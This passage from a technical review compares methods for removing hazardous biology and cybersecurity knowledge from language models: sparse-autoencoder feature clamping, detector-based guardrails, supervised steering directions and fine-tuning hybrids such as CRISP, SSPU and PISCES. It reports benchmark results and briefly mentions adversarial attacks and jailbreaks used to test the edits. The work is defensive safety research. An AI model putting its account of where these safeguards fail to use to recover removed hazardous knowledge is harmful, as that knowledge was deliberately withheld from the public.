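Refusal Clamp edits a feature unrelated to biology. Its trigger features mostly respond to viruses and epidemics, though the label of one refers to cybersecurity threats. The feature it changes is labelled as relating to refusal, so if the label is right, setting it to a large negative value should push the model away from refusing. When Khoriaty and colleagues tried an attack on one question, the edited model produced gibberish, as did the RMU model. Refusal Clamp resembles the decoder-swap control, in which random directions worked as well as biology directions in gemma-2b-it. Recognising the subject and then pushing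 hard in an unrelated direction seems to be enough to lower the score.

**Dynamic guardrails.** Muhamed and colleagues decide on a whole text at once:

1. For every feature, average its squared activation on the forget set and on the retain set. Keep the 5% of features with the highest ratio between the two, and from these take the 20 with the highest average on the forget set.
2. For any text, compute the share of tokens on which at least one of the 20 is active.
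3. Set the threshold so that 95% of Wikipedia texts fall below it.
4. Clamp all 20 features throughout any text above the threshold, and leave every other text alone.

The model kept 99.3% of its accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions. The advantage was larger on cybersecurity, where accuracy on the forget questions fell to 26.7%, compared with 52.7% for the original clamp and 88.0% for RMU. The guardrails also worked when the forget and retain sets were both BBC news articles. The score for knowledge of the forgotten articles fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while the score for the retained articles fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. RMU barely changed either score. This is fairly good evidence that the trigger can distinguish between similar texts.

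Muhamed and colleagues chose these features by squared activation, which measures how strongly a feature fires rather than its effect. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this measure is proportional to a feature's influence on the output. But the constant of proportionality differs between features, and they note that activation alone need not rank features by influence. With the original unconditional clamp, their selection lowered biology accuracy by 8% more on average than selection by frequency. In another run, they searched feature descriptions for "biology", took 20 features and adjusted the trigger, and this also beat RMU. The timing of the edit therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of features.

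In *LLM Neurosurgeon*, Zhou, Patil and colleagues also had success with features chosen by activation. The team, which included Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the original biology study, sought to suppress opinions on religion and politics in Gemma 2-9B. They compared sentences with and without the topic, selected features by how often they were active, and set them to zero. On adversarial prompts, the method did better than prompting, as judged by a language model. Setting features to zero had failed on biology questions, but this target was easier, because a model can avoid giving an opinion without losing any knowledge.

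ARIA, a test-time unlearning method, uses the SAE only to recognise the topic. For each feature, it records the share of tokens on which the feature is active, its highest activation, and its highest activation in the first 64 tokens of the answer. A linear classifier, trained on examples from the forget and retain sets, turns these numbers into a probability that the answer concerns the forget topic. ARIA lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.4 percentage points in Gemma-3-1B-it and 0.5 in a small DeepSeek reasoning model, while RMU lowered it by 2.5 and 3.8 points respectively.

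ARIA scores 0% because the edited model answers "I don't know", which always counts as wrong. Guessing would score about 25%, and RMU had already brought Gemma down to 25.7%. The gap between the two methods therefore reflects refusing versus guessing, not a difference in knowledge. On TOFU, which asks about invented authors, one measure compares the edited model with a model that never saw the forgotten authors. A perfect match would score 100%, but ARIA scored 0.01% and RMU 3.05%.

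### How much of the gain comes from the detector

Li, Duan and colleagues prove that if ARIA's replacement answer reveals nothing, the average leakage of forgotten knowledge is at most the detector's miss rate times the worst possible leak. They also prove that the average damage to other answers is at most the false-alarm rate times the worst possible damage. Neither bound depends on the SAE's decoder directions.

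In dynamic guardrails, the clamp causes the forgetting and the detector keeps the side effects low. When Muhamed and colleagues used strong clamps without the detector, the biology answers still disappeared, but MMLU accuracy fell. With the detector, it stayed above 99%. RMU would probably benefit from a detector too. A company could send flagged texts to the RMU model and everything else to the original, which would remove most of RMU's side effects. None of the three studies tested this, so the guardrails' lead over RMU partly reflects the fact that they had a detector and RMU did not.

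A company that already has a good detector could also refuse to answer and not edit any features. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, tried several simple filters of this kind on TOFU. When the model had to forget 20 authors, the results were:

| Filter on the model's answers | Forget questions refused (%) | Retain questions answered correctly (%) |
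|---|---|---|
| Search for the authors' names | 92 | 100 |
| GPT-4, asked whether the answer concerns one of the authors | 92 | 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 97 | 93 |
| Llama-2-7B, asked the same question as GPT-4 | 92.5 | 21 |

A plain name search did about as well as GPT-4. Invented authors are an easy case because each has a name to search for, while no short list of words separates dangerous virology from harmless virology. Thaker and colleagues also warn that harmless rewording of multiple-choice questions can complicate the results on WMDP. The last row of their table shows that a poor filter can make a model nearly useless.

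Work on unlearning without SAEs now includes filters and classifiers as baselines. *ICCU* (2026) compares its method with a prompted language model that filters questions and with a simple trained classifier, and *GUARD* (2025) includes output filtering. Khoriaty, Muhamed, Li and their colleagues compared their methods with fine-tuning or other SAE edits, but not with an ordinary classifier that refuses. Until someone makes that comparison, we have little reason to think the SAE edit adds much when a company controls the model and a refusal is acceptable.

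The detector also didn't need to be very precise to get the biology results. The guardrails only had to preserve performance on the same four MMLU subjects as in the original test, so a detector that flagged every biology question would have done well. Harmless virology questions would be a much harder test.

An SAE may still make a better detector in that people can inspect it. When ARIA wrongly blocked some harmless answers, its developers traced the errors to particular features. One, feature 33029, was most active on confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the cybersecurity training examples. The classifier had partly learned a style of answering, so it blocked an answer to a simple arithmetic question. An ordinary classifier could learn the same shortcut, but the shortcut would probably be harder to find.

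## The case for supervised directions

Nearly all the methods for removing knowledge with SAE features use labelled text. Farrell and colleagues, for example, compared papers related to bioweapons with Wikipedia articles to decide which features to clamp. Anyone with two such sets of text can also compute a direction without an SAE, and that direction doesn't have to match one in the SAE's dictionary. Supporters of supervised directions conclude that people should use labelled examples to find a concept they already know they want to control, and use SAEs mainly to discover unfamiliar concepts.

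### Computing a direction from examples

The simplest method, difference of means, takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept (h⁺) and subtracts the average on texts that don't (h⁻):

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of w to the activation:

h′ = h + αw

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. The dot product h · w also works as a detector. The method needs examples of both kinds, but no training.

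A linear probe turns h · w into a probability that the concept is present,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−h · w))

and training adjusts w to minimise −ln p on texts with the concept and −ln(1 − p) on texts without it. The resulting w can also serve as a steering direction.

A direction that detects a concept well may steer badly. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (s + n, n), where s is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and n is unrelated variation that averages zero. The difference between the mean activations with and without the concept is (1, 0), and steering along it changes only the coordinate that carries the concept. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels n and leaves s. But steering along (1, −1) also changes the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept.

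A trained steering vector avoids this problem by learning from the model's output. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts w to maximise

Σ ln P(next token | earlier tokens, with h + w in place of h)

over responses that express the concept. This requires only positive examples, but each training step has to run the model forwards and backwards.

### 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with SAEs, fine-tuning and prompting. The tests used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with edits at two layers of each. The 500 concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the model under test generated 72 ordinary responses. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the data for one concept cost less than a cent.

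The detection test used about 72 new texts per concept. Some were deliberately difficult, such as those that used a related word in a different sense. The score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

In the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions for each concept. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

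score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

It is zero if any of the three is zero. An excellent answer that leaves out the concept therefore scores 0, and so does one that repeats the concept and ignores the question. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, picked the best one on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
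|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning of activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA, light fine-tuning of weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

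Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. It was the only supervised direction that came close to fine-tuning. Difference of means beat the labelled SAE feature on only about 60% of concepts, and probes and trained steering vectors did worse than SAEs. Labelled examples gave a clear advantage in detection, but in steering the advantage depended on how the researchers used them.

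The comparison may also be unfair to SAEs. If a feature's published label is wrong, the supervised methods still learn from good examples of the labeled concept, while the SAE has to steer with a feature for something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' low scores. Using the training examples to choose features fixed most of the detection problem but did not improve steering. This fits Arad and colleagues' distinction between features that detect a word and features that promote it.

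### What later work did to the ranking

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled SAE features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A feature got a tag if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. In Gemma-2-9B, features labelled using several of the forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but worse than prompting.

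Part of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher on these simple tags. But the selected features steered better than random ones even with their original labels, so the selection helped too. Since the selection relied on labelled posts, this result is stronger evidence for using SAE directions than for working without supervision.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) also reports a higher LoRA baseline on Gemma-2-2B, 0.914 compared with about 0.64 in the original AxBench results. A "shift adapter" scored 0.867. The researchers chose the learning rate that gave the best steering, so matching the old LoRA score may be weak evidence of how SAEs compare with well-tuned fine-tuning.

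Supervised directions have also improved. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduces RePS, which trains a direction on preferences. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the training objective is for the model to prefer a response that contains the concept when the direction promotes it, and the neutral response when the direction suppresses it. RePS narrowed the gap to prompting in four sizes of Gemma. It also suppressed concepts under attacks that got past instructions in the prompt. Suppression is closer to unlearning than AxBench's original steering test, which only tests adding a concept.

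Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treated a prompt as a form of steering. They subtracted the model's activations without the prompt from those with it, and found that the prompt changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. An ordinary steering vector changes every token by the same amount. They therefore learned a strength for each token,

h′ = h + α · ReLU(h · v + b) · w

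and trained v, b and w to imitate the prompt's effect. Their best versions compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

AxBench measures side effects only through relevance and fluency. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Every activation-editing method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. For example, applying Heyman and Vandeputte's method at all layers of the 9B model raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2, but lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale.

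Yang and colleagues also found that methods that learn their intervention tended to offer a better trade-off than methods that don't, such as difference of means and SAE features. When they gave the models instructions in other languages, the concept usually still appeared, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent.

### A task on which SAEs caught up

The main counterexample is the task in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by three attributes: the correct name, the repeated name and which of the two comes first. Every value of an attribute gets its own supervised feature, such as

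u(Mary) = mean activation when the correct name is Mary − overall mean

To change Mary to Mike, they edited the activation to

a′ = a − u(Mary) + u(Mike)

The overall mean cancels, so this edit adds a difference of means. The researchers applied it to groups of attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) that earlier research had linked to this task. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then gave the same next word as when they inserted the real activations from the sentence about Mike. The supervised edits had near-perfect accuracy.

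An SAE edit could remove one feature and add one, which gave it the same freedom as a supervised edit. A greedy search picked the two features that brought the activation closest to the activation for Mike. The researchers also measured how much of the reconstruction the edit removed. Without this check, a dictionary with one feature for every combination of names and word order could pass the test by replacing everything at once.

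In the first version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues concluded that SAEs controlled the model less successfully than supervised features, but they soon revised this in a follow-up, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024). There they compared 14 training checkpoints at each of four sparsity penalties and kept the SAE whose edits came closest to the target activation. Gated SAEs, a newer design, nearly matched the supervised features in accuracy, though their edits removed more of the original activation. TopK SAEs with only three active features did even better in most cases.

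This is good evidence that training without labels can find directions about as useful as supervised ones. The edits were much worse in a control with frozen decoder directions, so the SAEs had learned something relevant to the task. But the successful SAEs were trained on 20,000 sentences of exactly this type, and SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse. Someone who wants to edit a chat model would normally have an SAE trained on web text.

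The researchers also needed to know the desired activation to choose which features to swap. When they instead chose the features whose meanings best matched "Mary" and "Mike", accuracy dropped noticeably. They therefore still needed labels, both to select the SAE and to choose the features.

### Concepts that nobody labelled

One objection to supervision is that it finds only what someone thought to label. Wu and colleagues reply that concepts can be added to a supervised dictionary one at a time without retraining, and they released dictionaries covering 16,000 concepts. However, their list of concepts came from the labels of SAE features, so the discovery still depended on SAEs. Wu and colleagues regard supervised dictionaries and SAEs as complementary.

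The objection has limited force for unlearning, because the target is known from the start, but it matters more for side effects. A researcher with a direction for dangerous biology has no list of the other concepts the direction might disturb, whereas an SAE at the same layer can at least show which of its features change.

The labels must also separate the concept from whatever tends to appear with it. A direction computed from bioweapons papers and Wikipedia would also pick up ordinary biology and academic style, as features chosen that way do. Adding harmless biology papers to the negative examples should help, just as distributed alignment search (DAS) separated city attributes better once its training included answers that should stay the same. For the sentence task, Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes "a crucial modeling decision". They took their attributes from an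 earlier study of how GPT-2 performs the task, and no comparable study exists for most concepts.

A further objection is that a direction without a readable label may be no easier to audit than fine-tuning. The objection is weaker for a difference of means, which an auditor can trace back to its source texts and recompute. A trained steering vector, like a fine-tuned model, comes with a description of its training goal, but the optimiser may have reached that goal in an unexpected way.

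With a single direction, unlike with changed weights, we can still compute h · w on new text and see when it is high. By this measure, the difference-of-means directions in AxBench fitted their labels much better than the SAE features did. But this check shows only when a direction is active, and a good result doesn't guarantee that steering with the direction will have the expected effect. The probes detected concepts as well as the difference-of-means directions did, but steered badly.

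### Directions that the model may not use

A supervised method that optimises for an effect may create that effect through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

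output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first also contains the number but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant: it could affect the output but is always zero.

For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping only the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third unit, gives the same output. The source exceeds the base by 4/√2 along this direction, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The difference between the inputs came from the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, and the swap used it to change the second unit, which is otherwise dormant.

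Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to learn a direction for the order of the two names, first in an MLP layer and then in the residual stream. An MLP layer processes each token separately. This one turns 3,072 internal values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected. In the table, 100% means that the swap removed the model's average preference for the correct name:

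| Part swapped | Preference removed (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helped the correct answer, but swapping one direction within it had a large opposite effect. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, although this part can have no effect by itself. The residual-stream direction passed the same test, and Makelov and colleagues argue that residual-stream directions are less prone to the illusion. AxBench and the tests on cities also edited the residual stream.

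In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that, under the test, even the third unit in the small network would count as illusory, though everyone accepts it as the correct answer. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a component (0, −0.4, 0.8) that cannot affect the output, because 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing this component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so the correct direction fails the test.

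Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction would overfit, and that researchers should train on many examples and test on new ones.

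The reply shows that the test is unreliable as a general definition. It is less convincing as an explanation of the MLP result, where swapping the whole activation had no useful effect. Both swaps in the small network also produce activations that never occur in normal use, when the first and third units are always equal and the second is zero. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tackles this wider problem by limiting how far an intervention moves activations from their normal range.

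The route an edit uses matters a great deal for claims that the edit removed knowledge, though it may not matter if the only aim is to change an answer. Makelov and colleagues show that a small change to a model's weights can rewrite a fact through a dormant route, whether or not those weights stored the fact. The original knowledge may therefore remain elsewhere in the model.

### Automating the search

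DAS normally needs someone to choose which tokens to edit, and a separate training run for each attribute. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, automate both with a second neural network, called a hypernetwork:

1. The hypernetwork reads a description of the concept, such as "the country of a city", along with the model's activations for a base prompt and a source prompt.
2. It pairs tokens in the base prompt with tokens in the source prompt.
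3. It builds a subspace for the concept, with 128 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions in the main experiments.
4. It swaps that subspace between the paired tokens.

On RAVEL with Llama-3-8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7% when Sun and colleagues trained a separate hypernetwork for each kind of entity, and 80.7% when they trained one for all five kinds. A version of DAS that always edits the last token of the name scored 76.0%. For cities, HyperDAS changed the target attribute in 71% of cases and preserved the others in 94%, compared with 56% and 78% for DAS. Training HyperDAS for one attribute took about 2.4 times as much computation as training DAS, but HyperDAS needed less memory than DAS for all 23 attributes together.

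A hypernetwork this flexible could also score well without finding the concept. The base prompt shows which attribute the question is about, so the hypernetwork could edit the activation only when that attribute matched the target. Sun and colleagues hid that part of the prompt from the hypernetwork. They also required each source token to match a single base token during testing. In one comparison, three versions scored about 94% when they could blend tokens, but two of them failed under the one-to-one rule.

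The best version usually read the attribute from the last token of the source name but wrote it to the second-last token of the base name. This also makes it harder to say where the concept is, because a concept with one location should be read from and written to the same place. A version that treated the two prompts alike did about as well on cities but much worse on verbs, and its average fell to 76.9%, barely above DAS.

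HyperDAS still learns from labelled pairs of prompts and their expected answers, so it reduces the work of locating a concept but not of labelling it. Sun and colleagues note that the method can succeed only if a linear subspace encodes the concept.

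## The case for combining features with fine-tuning

When someone edits a model by clamping a feature, others can read what the edit targets, but the edit is crude and lasts only while the clamp is applied. Fine-tuning with a method such as RMU changes the model persistently, but nobody can inspect the target. Several research groups have therefore tried to combine the two, using features to specify what should change and training to find the weight changes that achieve it.

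The most developed example is CRISP (Concept Removal via Interpretable Sparse Projections), which Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used public SAEs from 2024, so newer SAE designs can't explain any improvement over the original biology test.

### How CRISP chooses features

CRISP needs a target corpus and a retain corpus. For biology, both consist of abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. The target abstracts discuss expert-level virology and the retain abstracts discuss general biology, whereas Farrell and colleagues had used Wikipedia as their retain set. Ashuach and colleagues sampled 5,000 texts from each corpus and cut them to 1,000 characters. They then chose features separately at each of several layers:

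1. Count the tokens on which each feature is active in each corpus, and subtract the retain count from the target count.
2. Keep the k features with the largest difference. The best settings used a k between 10 and 50.
3. For each of these, add up its activation over the target corpus and divide by the same sum for the retain corpus. Drop the feature if the ratio is below 3.

The method uses both the difference and the ratio because either alone can mislead. Suppose a feature for commas is active on 410,000 target tokens and 400,000 retain tokens, and a feature for viral infection is active on 9,000 and 1,500. The comma feature has the larger difference, 10,000 against 7,500, but its ratio is probably close to 1, so step 3 removes it. With the ratio alone, a feature that is active on only three target tokens and no retain tokens would have a very high ratio and look important.

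### Three losses

CRISP then fine-tunes the model with LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a LoRA rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers. After training, the developer can add BA to W permanently.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

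loss = α L_unlearn + β L_retain + γ L_coherence

- L_unlearn is the average, over target tokens, of ā + λc. Here ā is the mean activation of the selected features and c is the mean activation of all features in the dictionary.
- L_retain is the average of ‖h′ − h‖² over retain tokens, where h′ is the new activation and h is the original model's.
- L_coherence is the same distance, measured only at the last layer, on 20 harmless passages about the target field. One of them explains how vaccines work.

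Ashuach and colleagues set the weight β to 0.99 and the other two weights to 0.01. These weights don't show how much each loss matters, because one loss measures activations and the others measure squared distances.

Because of the term λc, CRISP also mildly penalizes the activity of unselected features on virology text. In the best setting for biology on Llama, k was 10 and λ was 40. If all ten selected features pass the ratio test, each has a weight of 1/10 in the loss. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, every other feature has a weight of 40/32,000, or 0.00125, so 80 equally active unselected features count as much as one selected feature.

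The loss cannot push a feature below zero, so CRISP trains the model toward something like ablation, which failed when Farrell and colleagues tried it on a biology question. CRISP might still work, partly because it suppresses features at 13 layers of Llama, from layer 4 to layer 28. Information that bypasses the chosen features at one layer may still pass through chosen features at another. Training can also change the weights in ways that do more than subtract a decoder direction.

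### Results on biology

Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, a fine-tuning method that makes the model treat the target subject like a harmless alternative. They tried 200 settings for each method, chose the best on half of the WMDP questions and tested it on the other half. They measured related benign knowledge with high school and college MMLU questions, in biology for the biology test and in computer science for the cybersecurity test. A language model also rated the edited models' fluency from 0 to 2, based on how they continued 100 phrases such as "Antiviral medications work by blocking".

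| Test | Method | Target (%) | Related benign (%) | All MMLU (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama | Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Biology, Gemma | Original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama | Original | 41.0 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 1.27 |
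| | RMU | 33.7 | 55.0 | 61.2 | 0.68 |
| | CRISP | 29.4 | 53.0 | 58.9 | 1.14 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma | Original | 33.9 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 1.05 |
| | RMU | 28.7 | 36.0 | 44.8 | 0.64 |
| | CRISP | 27.3 | 38.0 | 46.3 | 0.81 |

On biology, CRISP clearly preserved more related knowledge than RMU. In Llama, CRISP removed slightly more of the target knowledge and lost under 3 points of ordinary biology, while RMU lost 9. In Gemma, RMU removed about 2 points more of the target knowledge but lost over 6 points of ordinary biology, while CRISP lost less than 1.

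The 2024 test had no such measure, so this is an improvement. It still leaves out introductory virology, the most difficult neighbouring topic, which counts here only as one subject in the MMLU average.

CRISP also leads on an overall score, the harmonic mean of five measures, with 60.1 for Llama biology against 52.5 for RMU. Most of that gap comes from fluency, since RMU would have scored 58.5 if it had been as fluent as CRISP and otherwise unchanged. The fluency test may favour CRISP a little, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both the 20 coherence passages used in training and the test phrases, and also rated the results. A fluency loss doesn't guarantee fluent text, though, because ELM also trains with one and scored only 0.25 on the same test.

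### Where the advantage shrinks

The case is weaker for cybersecurity. In Llama, RMU left the MMLU score unchanged, while CRISP lowered it by more than 2 points. RMU also preserved 2 points more on related computer science, though this is probably a difference of two questions on a test of about 100. CRISP still removed more of the cybersecurity knowledge. When Ashuach and colleagues plotted forgetting against related knowledge for all 200 settings, the three methods had similar trade-offs in Llama, and CRISP and RMU were comparable in Gemma. Gemma also had less cybersecurity knowledge to remove, since its score began only 9 points above guessing.

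RMU scored higher overall than CRISP at removing knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama, 58.0 to 53.8. CRISP removed more of that knowledge but left Llama's text less fluent. In Gemma, CRISP scored higher overall, 49.3 to 41.6.

A test by other researchers also gave mixed results. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, applied both methods to 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis. They tested the chat versions of the same two models:

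| Model and method | Target (%) | Similar topics (%) | Similar topics, written answers (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 73.3 | 89.2 | 81.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemma, RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 46.0 | 50.3 |
| Gemma, CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 41.9 | 52.6 |
| Llama, original | 84.4 | 92.4 | 79.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama, RMU | 22.8 | 78.0 | 44.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama, CRISP | 36.9 | 76.6 | 43.4 | 59.3 |

RMU did better than CRISP on every measure in Llama. In Gemma, CRISP removed much more of the target, but RMU kept slightly more knowledge of similar topics, such as other fantasy novels when the target was Harry Potter. Both methods badly damaged the models' knowledge of these similar topics, especially when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing one of four.

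The retain texts may explain why CRISP lost its main advantage. In the biology test, these texts came from the same field as the target, so CRISP could leave general biology features out of its selection. Suslik and colleagues instead used general sentences from Wikipedia. A feature for fantasy novels would rarely be active on those sentences, so CRISP could easily select it along with features for Harry Potter. Much of CRISP's precision may therefore depend on a good set of retain texts closely related to the target.

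### Projecting RMU's target

*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to RMU. Its method, SSPU, selects the features most and least related to the forget set and collects the decoder directions of each group. The directions of the most related features span a subspace R, and those of the least related features span a subspace S. Training then differs from RMU in two ways.

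SSPU projects RMU's random vector onto S before using it, so that activations should move towards something unrelated to the target. It also adds a penalty on weight changes outside R to RMU's loss:

λ ‖(I − P_R)(W′ − W)‖²

where P_R is the projection onto R and λ sets the strength of the penalty. These are the results for cybersecurity on gemma-2-2b-it, with two further tests of general ability, TruthfulQA on common misconceptions and GSM8K on school mathematics:

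| Method | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.6 | 56.8 | 49.2 | 43.8 |
| One feature steered at −200 | 29.9 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RMU | 27.1 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 39.8 |
| SSPU | 23.9 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 |

Training with features did far better than steering with one, although steering a single feature this hard is a weak baseline. The gain over RMU is small. Guessing would score 25%, so only about 2 of the 3.2 points between the two methods can reflect extra forgetting. The average of the three other scores rose by about one point. Wang and colleagues describe drawing a new random vector for each batch in their RMU baseline, while Li and colleagues keep one vector throughout, so the baseline may understate RMU's performance.

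S may also be more closely related to the target than SSPU assumes. Wang and colleagues call it orthogonal to all directions relevant to the forget set, but they build R and S separately, and nothing in the procedure makes them orthogonal. They used 1,024 features, and activations in this model have 2,304 dimensions. If R and S each had 1,024 dimensions and were otherwise random, a vector in S would on average have 44% of its squared length in R. Repeating the training with random subspaces of the same size would show whether the SAE is responsible for the gain.

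Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT, 2025) uses the SAE at a different point, ablating chosen concepts while the model trains. Ashuach and colleagues distinguish it from their own work because it aims to stop fine-tuning from generalising in unintended ways. It doesn't try to remove knowledge the model already has, so success at its own task would not settle whether features help with unlearning.

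### Editing the weights without training

If features identify the right directions, it might be possible to write the edit into the weights without any training. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, do this with a method called PISCES. It relies on the fact that the output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors stored in the weights:

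output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The numbers a depend on the text, but the vectors v do not. An SAE trained on MLP outputs can therefore also break down each v into features. PISCES works as follows:

1. Use the logit lens to find features that promote or suppress words related to the concept, and check them by hand.
2. For each of these features, find its highest reading m on any vector v in the layer.
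3. Select the vectors on which the feature's reading is at least τm, where τ is between 0 and 1.
4. On those vectors, set the feature to −μm, rebuild the vector with the decoder and put it back into the model.

If m is 4, τ is 0.5 and μ is 2, PISCES changes a vector's reading from 3 to −8 but leaves a vector with a reading of 1 unchanged. It leaves weakly related vectors alone because every rebuilt vector contains some reconstruction error, and many small errors can add up.

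Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts and asked open-ended questions about them. The scores are percentages of what the original model achieved:

| Method | Gemma: target | Gemma: similar topics | Gemma: MMLU | Llama: target | Llama: similar topics | Llama: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
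| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 |

PISCES had the best average on all six measures. Its lead over RMU was at most one point in Llama, well within the margins of error, but larger in Gemma. PISCES's success also depended on the question format. Suslik and colleagues, two of whom had worked on PISCES, left it out of their main comparison because it mostly stops the model from producing answers and does poorly on multiple-choice questions.

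PISCES's performance varied with the quality of its features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked whether each concept's features matched it closely or represented something broader, such as sport instead of baseball. Closer matches correlated with lower accuracy on the target concept (−0.72). Erasing concepts that needed many features tended to reduce MMLU scores more. The method worked best on golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, and less well on uranium, for which the SAE had no precise features. This is discouraging for safety uses, since uranium is closer than golf to the knowledge that people want to remove.

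### Training an SAE for the target

All these methods take an existing SAE and look for suitable features in it. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, train a new SAE to separate the target from everything else. They argue that ordinary training has little reason to do so. Suppose an activation is the sum of several uncorrelated parts, and part j has average squared length Eⱼ. If the SAE captures a share Cⱼ of that part, then under simplifying assumptions the reconstruction error is

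E₁(1 − C₁) + E₂(1 − C₂) + …

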